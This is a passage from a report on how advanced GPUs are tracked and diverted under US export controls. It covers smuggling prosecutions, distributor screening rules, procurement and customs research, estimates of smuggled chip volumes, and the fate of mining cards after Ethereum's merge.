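Sun has since pleaded guilty to his role, as MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* reports. EconoTimes adds that he admitted four counts and must testify if prosecutors ask him to. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion took place, but a court still has to decide what Liaw knew and did. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced charges against another man, Shuwei Shao, and alleged that the group had acted partly for the company Megaspeed, according to the US Department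 of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

According to The Daily Signal's account of the Zheng complaint, Supermicro helped stop a false $170 million order in early 2024. If the Liaw indictment is right, the company's checks later failed on orders worth many times as much. The most likely reason for the difference is that the later buyer had help from a co-founder and a regional manager, while Zheng and his alleged partners were outsiders. A seller's checks are much less effective when people who want the sale can overrule the staff who carry them out.

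### Missing records and false ones

Missing records and false records need different remedies. A record is missing when nobody wrote down a fact, such as the user's address, and false when the seller has an address on file but the machine is somewhere else.

Gigabyte, a Taiwanese maker of servers and graphics cards, seems to have been missing a record of what happened to some of its servers after it sold them. In November 2026, after reports that Gigabyte servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips had turned up in Shanghai, the company traced their serial numbers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reported that Gigabyte said it did not know how one of the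 servers, which holds 72 chips, had reached Shanghai. Gigabyte's record of its own sale may be accurate and still contain nothing about a later sale. If the customer had promised to keep the servers while planning to resell them, the record would also be false.

The Shanghai location came from a lender's paperwork. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that Chinese filings listed a rack of this type as security for a $14 million loan. The filings are useful because neither the borrower nor the lender had a reason to protect Gigabyte's account, but they are weaker evidence than a sighting because borrowers sometimes exaggerate what they own.

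Analysts usually measure gaps by coverage, the share of all units for which a record exists. To allow for false entries, they would need a second number:

share of units correctly located = coverage × (1 − share of records that are false)

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 10,000 servers and has a user and address on file for 9,000 of them. If 5% of those entries are false, the file correctly locates 8,550 servers, or 85.5% of those sold. The manufacturer can see the 1,000 missing entries and ask its resellers about them, but the 450 false entries look like the true ones and don't make the totals inconsistent.

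Forcing sellers to complete every field would leave fewer blanks but add false entries. Suppose resellers fill in the 1,000 blanks and get half of them right. The file now locates 9,050 servers correctly, 500 more than before, but it also contains 950 false entries and no longer shows which locations the resellers didn't know.

Inspectors would have to visit a random sample of the addresses to estimate the share of false entries. If they visited 100 and found the servers missing at five, the true rate would probably lie between 2% and 11%. A file can also be false for only part of an order. In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. An inspector who found one of the other 56 at the declared address might have wrongly concluded that the record was accurate for the whole order.

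### What carries over to small fleets

These cases mainly concern data-centre servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Gaming cards may have played some part in the EarthMade case, since two of them appear in the headline of Connor (2026), *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA smuggling scheme*. But the RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, so it can't have been in servers that EarthMade bought in 2023 and 2024.

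Prosecutions also can't show how common false files are, because investigators choose cases where they already suspect a crime. A hospital that buys two workstations has no obvious reason to lie about where it will put them. Its file is more likely to be out of date or to list the finance department's address. For most small fleets, missing and outdated records are probably a bigger problem than lies.

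A small buyer who wanted to lie would face fewer checks. The seller and the chip maker each did a compliance review of the $170 million order. For an order of two workstations, the buyer's name might be automatically checked against a government list, but nobody would visit to count the machines.

Janford is the closest of the cases to a small fleet. Law enforcement stopped 50 H200s, enough to fill only about six standard eight-GPU servers. A little-known company had allegedly arranged the purchase. A buyer could also split a larger order between several resellers, much as a shopper can get around one shop's purchase limit by going to another.

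Inspection becomes much more expensive as sites get smaller. At eight GPUs each, 2,107 servers would contain 16,856 GPUs, and an auditor could see them all in a few warehouses. If the same number of GPUs were in offices with four each, the auditor would have to visit 4,214 addresses.

Much of the evidence in these cases also came from criminal investigations. In another prosecution, investigators followed more than 20 shipments and numerous payments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese nationals arrested in the U.S. over GPU smuggling*. A government that only wanted to count small sites would have no grounds to read their owners' messages or bank statements. It could ask resellers for their service records, and these would confirm where many honest customers keep their machines. But a buyer with something to hide could decline the support contract, and the reseller might then have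 no records from after the day of delivery.

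## Electronics distributors and export screening

The US Export Administration Regulations restrict some products by destination, user and purpose. A company that exports a workstation may therefore have to find out what the buyer will do with it, although a reseller could sell the same machine domestically without knowing. The rules also cover many goods that foreign distributors resell, such as some chips made in Taiwan with American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rules but leaves most of the checking to companies. The companies keep the buyer records themselves, and officials see many of them only on request.

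### An order for two servers

Suppose that in early November 2026 a large distributor in Miami received an order from a reseller in São Paulo for two servers, each with eight H200 GPUs. The reseller said the servers were for a Brazilian company that maps oil fields.

The distributor first classifies the product, which means finding its export control code. The manufacturer usually supplies this. For an AI chip, the code depends mainly on a figure called total processing performance (TPP):

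TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. An RTX 4090 gaming card does about 661 trillion, for a TPP of about 5,300. Export controls start at a TPP of 4,800 for most chips and lower for some that are meant for data centres. A distributor that picks the wrong export classification code may skip the later screening questions.

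Next, the distributor uses software to compare the names of the reseller, the oil-mapping company and the freight forwarder with government lists of restricted companies and people. The software has to allow for misspellings and different ways of writing foreign names, so it also flags innocent customers. If it wrongly flags 1% of 50,000 accounts, staff have to clear 500 false alarms, perhaps to find a handful of real matches. A clean result shows only that the names weren't on the lists, so a front company founded last month would pass.

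The distributor then checks the destination and the use. The product code and the country together show whether the order needs a licence, but some uses, such as work on nuclear weapons or missiles, can require one for almost any destination. In early November 2026, most Brazilian companies could receive these two servers without a licence.

Distributors often ask for an end-use statement when the product is sensitive, though US rules don't require one for every order. The buyer names the user, place and purpose, and normally promises not to re-export the goods without permission. The São Paulo reseller can name its customer, but a reseller that buys for stock doesn't have one yet, so it may state only that it will resell the servers in Brazil.

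Staff also have to resolve any warning signs. The bureau's list includes a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and a customer who turns down routine installation or maintenance. Without a convincing explanation, staff should stop the order or apply for a licence. Not asking doesn't protect the company, because the regulations treat awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and officials may infer that awareness from "willful avoidance of facts".

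Finally, the distributor keeps the file, normally for five years under US rules. The period runs from the latest of the export, any later re-export or diversion the company knows about, and the end of the transaction. Authorised officials of the bureau, the customs service or any other US government agency may inspect and copy the file, but the public has no such right under these rules.

### Who owns the buyer

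Whether an order needs a licence can also depend on who owns the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send them advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. If the oil-mapping company belonged to a Luxembourg holding company owned by a group in Shenzhen, the distributor would need a licence even if all three names passed the list check and the servers stayed in Brazil.

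This requirement dates from November 2023, although Fusion Worldwide, in *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers*, presented it as a new test that replaced a check on destination. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters had asked whether the requirement still applied. A January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, had folded it into a worldwide licensing system that the government later decided not to enforce. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified existing requirements.

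Sellers seem to have taken ownership more seriously afterwards. Fusion Worldwide, a distributor, reported in July, citing the Financial Times and Reuters, that NVIDIA had removed more than half of its approved Asian buyers of advanced AI chips and sent staff to inspect data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Fusion added that most distributors and resellers "were never built" to trace a buyer's full chain of owners. It has an interest in saying so because it advertises its own vetting, but the claim is plausible, since an ordinary customer account has a field for the buyer's name but none for the company that owns the buyer's parent.

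A separate rule would also make list screening harder. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, so a distributor could no longer rely on checking a subsidiary's own name. The bureau suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended through 10 January 2027.

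### Licences for five more countries

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule, effective 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in these countries, three of which appear in the alleged smuggling routes described earlier. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November.

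If the Miami distributor had shipped its servers after that, it would probably have needed a licence. Officials would have learned who the user was from the application before the goods left, whereas earlier the name might have stayed in the company's file. The new requirement doesn't apply to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. For these five countries, the government should therefore receive buyer records that it previously had to request from sellers.

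The rule also covers computing power that data centres rent out. According to Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. That is about 760 H200s or 2,270 RTX 4090s. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit just by splitting one system between buildings. Few owners of small fleets will need to consider the limit, because an office with four RTX 4090s has a TPP of only about 21,000, and it would take nearly 570 such offices to reach 12 million.

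### Gaming cards and their exception

The RTX 4090 is only a little above the 4,800 limit, and its makers sell it for games. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that exports of high-end gaming cards to China needed a licence in about 2024. They qualified for an exception, at the bureau's discretion, because the cards were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". Chinese buyers therefore probably had partial legal access to the cards, as well as some illegal access.

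IAPS estimated that the best gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered about three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. A well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or millions of these cards over ten years, though better rules and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. IAPS did not think this would let China keep up with the leading AI developers. It expected data-centre GPUs to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and the whole stockpile of gaming cards to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

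IAPS recommended that the bureau grant the exception only to exporters that commit to checking their customers properly. It also suggested that GPU makers void the warranty on gaming cards they suspect were used in a data centre in a country of concern. This might deter some buyers, but it would also mean that those cards no longer appear in board partners' return records.

The exception IAPS described is probably Notified Advanced Computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), an exporter that uses it to supply China, or a company headquartered there, must notify the bureau and enter a special code in the electronic export filing. Exporters can normally skip this filing for goods worth less than $2,500, but the legal news site JD Supra reported that they can't do so for a group of product codes ending in ".z", which covers many products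 containing advanced chips. If an exporter classifies an RTX 5090 under one of these codes, exporting even a single card at the official price of $1,999 should leave a government record, while a US shop can sell the same card without recording the buyer's name.

The exception appears to still apply after the changes of 2026. The May guidance still refers exporters to licence exceptions, and the summary of the November rule lists no change for gaming cards. But Morrison Foerster says the new control on rented computing power includes ".z" products, so it can apply to a large collection of gaming cards. For an RTX 5090 going to Singapore or one of the other four countries, an exporter has to check the card's exact code and whether an exception applies.

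Exporters that can't use an exception for China may now find a licence easier to get. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. An RTX 4090, with a bandwidth of about 1,000 gigabytes per second, is well within both limits. But the easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and board partners build most of their cards in Asia.

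### How four chip makers oversaw their distributors

A manufacturer that sells through distributors depends on them to screen buyers. In September 2023 the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began examining how well Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and Analog Devices kept their chips out of Russian weapons, an inquiry described in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The inquiry concerned missile and drone components, not graphics cards, but like GPUs, these chips pass through distributors and traders, and AMD is NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs.

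The subcommittee's majority staff found that none of the four companies audited all its distributors' export checks every year. The staff also looked at how the companies responded to Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapon parts.

| Company | Audits of distributors' export checks | Requests from Conflict Armament Research | Company's reply or plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | Only after a specific concern | More than 100 since August 2022, none answered by July 2024 | Contracts allow audits; began researching the requests in February 2024 |
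| Intel | No routine audits; some commercial audits included export checks | 31 answered, more than two thirds after six months or longer | New export policies under review |
| AMD | In every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year | 23 answered, in about three to four months | Extra audit in 2024 of whom distributors sell to |
| Analog Devices | In every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year | 20 received, no engagement by March 2024 | Contacted the group in July 2024; annual audits of all distributors from fiscal 2025 |

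The answers varied in quality as well as speed. AMD gave the manufacturing date and, where it had them, the shipping date, the distributor and the intended user. Intel answered one question about distributors by referring to the public list on its website. AMD's replies show that a manufacturer can sometimes trace a part beyond the first sale.

All four companies told the subcommittee that their direct customers were not the main source of diverted chips. The subcommittee's staff answered that the chips must then be coming from those customers' own buyers, which made the distributors' checks more important. In July 2023, an informant sent Texas Instruments the names of diverted product families and photos of boxes supposedly bound for Russia. The company traced the problem to a customer of its largest distributor and blocked that customer, but it did not audit the distributor's export checks.

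AMD said it had not audited its own compliance department since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because it had found no specific problems there. This is a weak reason, since companies use audits to find problems they don't yet know about. An AMD audit official also told the staff that distributor audits were "not difficult". The extra audit AMD planned for 2024 would test whether distributors sold its products to the customers they reported. Few outsiders could test point-of-sale reports this way, because they would need the distributor's own files.

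Texas Instruments also sold chips directly on its website. When the bureau asked about an online buyer who appeared to be helping Russia, the company could supply only a checkbox the buyer had ticked to deny being a military user. Texas Instruments replied that it also explains the export rules on its website and requires customers to accept them. A ticked box may help a prosecutor show that a buyer lied, but investigators can't use it to identify who received the chips.

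Manufacturers were able to identify possible diversion by comparing their existing records with outside data. In early 2024 the bureau gave each company customs data and asked it to look for the same names among its customers and, where it had the records, its distributors' customers. All four found buyers who might be diverting chips to Russia and took steps to stop selling to them. AMD then ran a special report with commercial risk software and found 11 more such buyers. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that the companies could have obtained similar data at least several months earlier.

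Analog Devices had already formed a team to look for suspicious patterns in point-of-sale reports, customers' outstanding orders and stock levels. It said the team blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal 2023. The company already kept these records for ordinary commercial reasons.

The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal (2024), in *Letter to Secretary Raimondo*, blamed the companies' gaps partly on the bureau's decision not to require certain compliance steps. Fortune (2024) reported that a follow-up report by the subcommittee called the Commerce Department's own efforts "inadequate" and recommended more funding. The bureau offers free reviews of companies' compliance plans, but in fiscal 2022 and 2023 it reviewed only four from chip-related companies.

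### Buyers outside the export files

A distributor's file on a business export of controlled products can include the user, the site and the purpose. But most domestic buyers never appear in such a file. The distributor that supplied the shop in Leeds sold its 600 cards within Britain. It may screen a trader's name when the trader opens an account, but it has little reason to ask which office will get each card. In the United States, the ownership test covers only destinations abroad, so a Chinese-owned company can generally buy controlled GPUs in California without a licence if the seller doesn't know that it plans to export them.

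Export screening may identify the users of only a small share of cards. A hypothetical distributor sells 10,000 cards a year, 2,000 of them abroad, and asks for end-use statements for 600 of the exported cards because they are controlled models. Half of the statements name a user and the rest mention only resale, so the distributor has a stated user for 300 cards, or 3% of its sales. Even if every statement were true, they would be a poor sample of all buyers, because exports and expensive models would be heavily overrepresented.

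The buyer or reseller writes the end-use statement. A distributor can check that the company exists and that its business fits the order, but it usually can't see what happens after delivery, and it has little commercial reason to visit a customer who has paid. Officials can visit some customers, but not many. From January to October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of goods that the United States and its allies especially wanted to keep from it. These imports were recorded in more than 800,000 transactions, averaging about $11,000 each, roughly the price of one well-equipped workstation. Visits to check 10,000 of those transactions would have covered about one in 80.

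In the Supermicro case, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before the government inspection, and Sun then answered questions while posing as a law firm assistant, according to EconoTimes. Some researchers want chips to report their own location, which could reduce the need for such visits.

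## Rebuilding chip flows from trade and tender records

Researchers outside government can't demand a distributor's sales files, but they can read public bodies' purchasing notices, buy customs records and look up companies in official registers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, combined all three in a September study to try to map how restricted NVIDIA chips reach China, without following any chip individually.

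### Tenders, customs records and company registers

When a Chinese university buys expensive equipment, it usually publishes a tender describing what it wants and later a notice naming the winning supplier and the price. Together these can identify the user, the model, the quantity and the purpose, which few sales records do. C4ADS examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 per chip.

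The researchers identified chips from product descriptions and counted only those that a document named. This work is slow because a few restricted GPUs are often one line in a large order covering many products. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on the same contracts, gives the example of a state research institute for telecommunications that ordered four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". It also lists a facial recognition server that Minzu University of China ordered for smart classrooms, but it names no chip, so anyone counting GPUs would have to leave the server out or guess. Buyers can also describe a chip without naming it, for instance by asking for 141 gigabytes of memory per card, the amount in an H200.

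The next step is to identify the buyer and supplier. C4ADS looked up companies in WireScreen, a commercial database of Chinese firms, and checked universities against a public list of their defence ties. The supplier of the four A100s was a subsidiary of the technology group Tsinghua Unigroup and was not an authorised NVIDIA distributor in June 2026. In a 2024 project with *The New York Times*, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Some were on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

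The customs record for a shipment typically lists the exporter, the importer, a description of the goods and their value. Several firms collect these records and sell access to them. Researchers search them for companies that import restricted chips and export similar goods to China. The 2024 project found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to Beijing. Without serial numbers, the records can't prove that these were the same machines.

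C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. EarthMade, the Californian reseller, allegedly paid about $280,000 per server, so many of these shipments may have been a single server. AEOW/INPACT (2025), another investigative group, had earlier used trade data in the same way to trace chips through two countries in Asia.

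National totals are easier to get but much less specific. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, almost as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. Investigators can use a jump like that to decide which country to look at, but Malaysia was also building large data centres, which would produce the same jump.

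Company registers help researchers trace ownership, which can determine whether a sale needs a licence. A register lists a company's shareholders. If one is another company, the researcher looks that up too, continuing until they reach a person, a government or a country with a closed register. C4ADS did this for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, and found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, published in *Time*, Ganguly (2026) used corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment. Neither finding shows where Megaspeed's chips are.

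### What a tender can prove

A supplier can win a contract and never deliver. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the Entity List, named a supplier for two H200 cards at a total price of 874,700 yuan. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reported this as a purchase, but EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) noted that the notice did not confirm delivery or where the cards came from.

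The same disagreement arose over a larger study. Costello (2026), an analyst at WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies involved in them. He said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. But according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, the records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips, not the final delivery. Costello is probably right overall, since buyers would be unlikely to keep awarding contracts for years if nothing arrived, but the records don't show whether the chips in any particular contract were delivered.

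A delivered chip may also have entered China lawfully. When Reuters found restricted chips in Chinese tenders in 2024, the AI adviser Neil Sahota told IT Brew (2024) that the chips could have arrived before the ban. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers with sanctioned Nvidia*. Exporters could sell A100s to China without a licence until 2022, so a dealer might have had old stock. This explanation fits the H200 less well, because that chip came out after the controls began.

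C4ADS says its totals "almost certainly understate" the real volume, since its contracts cover only about six months and it counted only chips that a document named. Those are strong reasons, and private companies, which don't normally publish tenders, are a further gap. C4ADS also argues that if such cases turn up in public records at all, there must be more that don't. That reason is weaker because it gives no idea how many more there are. Other errors could make the totals too high. The totals could include chips that never arrived, or count the same chip twice, once in one of the 50 shipments and again when a university bought it.

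### Epoch AI's estimate of the whole flow

At $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, bringing the total C4ADS documented to roughly 500, excluding Megaspeed's imports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved about 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025. By that estimate, C4ADS would have found about one in 900 smuggled chips.

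Epoch expresses its main results in H100-equivalents, which convert other chips into the number of NVIDIA H100s with the same computing speed. It made two estimates. For the diversion side, it added up allegations from indictments and news reports about chips leaving the legal sales chain. These came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of that. Epoch then reduced the total for claims that may be false or shipments that never reached China, and raised it for smuggling that nobody has detected. In simplified form:

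smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the 282,000 reached China and investigators have detected 25% of all smuggling, the total is 564,000. If they have detected only 10%, it is 1.41 million, and if they have detected 80%, it is 176,000. Epoch bases its central value of about 25% on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The main text gives a plausible range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

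Reporters in 2024 had found between 70 and 100 dealers reselling chips in China. To estimate resales, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its range for a dealer's yearly sales runs from 204 to 12,000 chips. With 75 dealers, the low figure would give about 15,000 chips a year and the high one 900,000. Such extreme totals are unlikely because Epoch let sales vary from dealer to dealer.

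| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion side | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale side | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

A smuggled chip normally leaves the legal supply chain once and is sold in China once, so it belongs in both estimates. Adding the two medians would give 1.23 million and count most chips twice. Epoch instead treated the estimates as separate measurements of the same flow and averaged them.

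Double counting can also happen within one side. Epoch listed Megaspeed and the main buyer in the Supermicro case separately because they appeared to be different companies. But if the Supermicro group acted partly for Megaspeed, as prosecutors now allege, both entries may include some of the same servers. The total of 282,000 would then be too high by up to the 111,000 listed for Megaspeed.

The combined range is narrower than either of the others, partly because it is an average. Averaging reduces error when the two estimates go wrong for unrelated reasons, but these rely on some of the same news reports, so their errors may be related. Other estimates are of limited help as a check. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, using what CNAS (2025) described as an extrapolation from known cases. Epoch's figure for that year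 is 169,000, but Epoch based much of its resale method on CNAS's earlier work.

The upper end of Epoch's smuggling estimate is more than five times the lower end. At the lower end, smuggling is a secondary source of computing power for China, and at the upper end it exceeds all legal sources. The estimate also contains no addresses, so it can't be used to find the chips.

### Megaspeed: imports against a count on site

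Megaspeed is a rare case where customs records can be compared with a physical count. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and soon became NVIDIA's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware containing 136,000 GPUs, according to Crypto News Navigator, which cites Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* cites another trade database, ImportGenius, for nearly $2 billion of purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The larger figure covers two countries and probably a longer period.

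NVIDIA's staff also visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to a news report that Epoch AI quotes. That leaves 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

Some or all of them could have gone to China. But they could also have been in storage, at a site NVIDIA didn't visit, or on their way to an unfinished data centre. Customs records can also lead to overcounting. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, each country would record an import, and an analyst who added the two would count it twice. Dated export records from Malaysia and Indonesia would help to test some of these explanations.

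Thairath reports that NVIDIA has repeatedly said it found no evidence of diversion. The company has a commercial interest in that answer, since it supplied many of the chips and also did the counting. Epoch considered it possible that none of the missing chips had reached China.

The import records don't show who uses the 86,000 GPUs that NVIDIA did find, because they name only the owner, Megaspeed. Megaspeed rents capacity at many of its sites to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Crypto News Navigator, and a spokesperson said the services were permitted.

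The US investigation was still open in November 2026. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had begun looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments did not say how many chips the inspectors had found.

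*US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Singapore's police had found no offence but had warned the chief executive and barred her from returning. Inquiries were continuing. The US Commerce Secretary withdrew from a public Senate hearing on Megaspeed and NVIDIA in early December, according to *Secretary Of Commerce Howard Lutnick Reverses Decision To Appear Before Senate Banking* (Alois, 2026).

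### Why gaming cards are harder to see

Some public tenders include gaming cards. One C4ADS example is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800 data-centre GPUs and ten RTX 4090s, to control a container terminal remotely. The university had not yet awarded the contract. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Tsinghua University awarded contracts for chips including the RTX 5090, according to WireScreen. A far larger tender, described in a news report carried by LexisNexis, was for a planned computing centre in Urumqi with 12,000 RTX 4090s and more than 8,000 H200s.

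Tenders may be one of the best sources on small groups of GPUs at public universities and hospitals. But governments often require a public notice only above a certain value, and a department that buys two cards may stay below it. Private buyers, such as architecture firms and film studios, have no duty to publish their purchases.

Customs records are much less useful for tracking gaming cards than servers. The international six-digit product codes group graphics cards with other computer units and parts. Some countries add more digits, but a researcher usually needs the written description to tell an RTX 5090 from a cheap office card, and a description such as "computer parts" doesn't distinguish them. The declared value can help identify a $300,000 server, but a carton of gaming cards could be worth the same as a carton of many other components.

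Cards are also small enough to send by courier or carry in a suitcase. Countries often allow simpler declarations for low-value parcels, and a courier may declare many parcels together. Trade databases can also miss cards because the shipping manifests that US authorities publish cover sea freight, while expensive, light electronics often travel by air.

Many sales never cross a customs border. Sellers need no customs declaration to send cards from one European Union country to another, for example. The card in Leeds probably entered Britain on a pallet addressed to the distributor, so the import record would name the distributor and give a warehouse address. The later sales inside Britain produced no customs record.

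## Used cards after Ethereum stopped mining

Most sales records cover new cards. Used cards are often resold by private individuals who keep no sales records. The best-documented surge in resales came in 2022, when the cryptocurrency network Ethereum ended mining, which had been the main source of income from millions of GPUs.

### How the merge ended mining

Until 15 September 2022, Ethereum paid miners for guessing the answers to a mathematical puzzle. That day, a software change called the merge gave the job of adding new blocks to people who deposited 32 ether, then worth about $50,600, and guessing no longer earned anything on the network. Miners could switch their cards to smaller currencies, but these pay out a roughly fixed amount, so each miner's share shrank as others arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) reports that an RTX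 3090 had earned about $2.80 a day. In the outlet's tests just after the merge, the same mining service paid about $0.65 a day, less than the $0.80 of electricity the card used.

### Counting the mining fleet

Nobody had a list of the cards that were mining, but as with the 2017–2018 boom, dividing the network's public hashrate by an average card's hashrate gives a rough count.

*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) puts Ethereum's hashrate at 874 trillion guesses per second a week before the merge, when mining stopped. The output of an average card can be estimated from *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021), an analysis of electricity use that McDonald later extended to the merge. By then, typical hardware made 0.48 million guesses per second for each watt, and the median card drew 109 watts. Multiplying the two gives about 52 million guesses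 per second per card, and dividing the total hashrate by that gives 16.7 million cards.

The efficiency figure is the weakest input. McDonald took it from benchmarks, which favour popular and profitable hardware. A sample of miners in one pool in late 2021 gave 0.38, and data from a program for managing mining machines gave 0.34. Those values raise the count to 21 million or 24 million, though both samples were almost a year old by the merge and miners had kept buying newer cards. Some of the hashrate also came from machines built only for mining. If they supplied a tenth of it, the count would fall from 16.7 million to 15 million.

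Published estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware calculated that the network's hashrate equalled that of 9.5 million RTX 3080s, but thought 20 million cards more likely because many were older and slower. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* used spending instead. At an average price of $1,056, $15 billion would have bought about 14.2 million cards between late 2020 and March 2022. That total leaves out cards miners already owned and includes any they sold before the merge, so it should not match the hashrate count exactly.

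The pool data also suggest how the cards were grouped. McDonald found that 31% of the pool's machines were slow enough to contain a single card, but they produced only 3% of its hashrate. Machines that typically held about six cards produced roughly three quarters of it. If the whole network looked like this pool, about half a million cards were mining alone in someone's PC. The data don't show whether a six-card machine was in a garage or in a warehouse with a thousand others.

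Some pools also marked each block with the name of the server that received it, such as one in western Europe. McDonald used these marks to assign 42% of blocks to a region, and the known locations of pools to assign another 48%. These assignments can show roughly how much mining took place on each continent, but they can't identify the buildings where it happened.

### Where the cards went

Miners at first moved many of the cards to other currencies. Kiffer and colleagues converted the hashrate of 20 smaller networks to its Ethereum equivalent and found that the increase right after the merge equalled at least 41% of Ethereum's former hashrate. More than five months later, it still equalled at least 12%. For a fleet of 16.7 million cards, those shares correspond to about 6.8 million cards at the peak and 2 million afterwards. The researchers also found forum posts by miners who kept mining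 at a loss because they hoped prices would rise, wanted the heat or believed in the cause.

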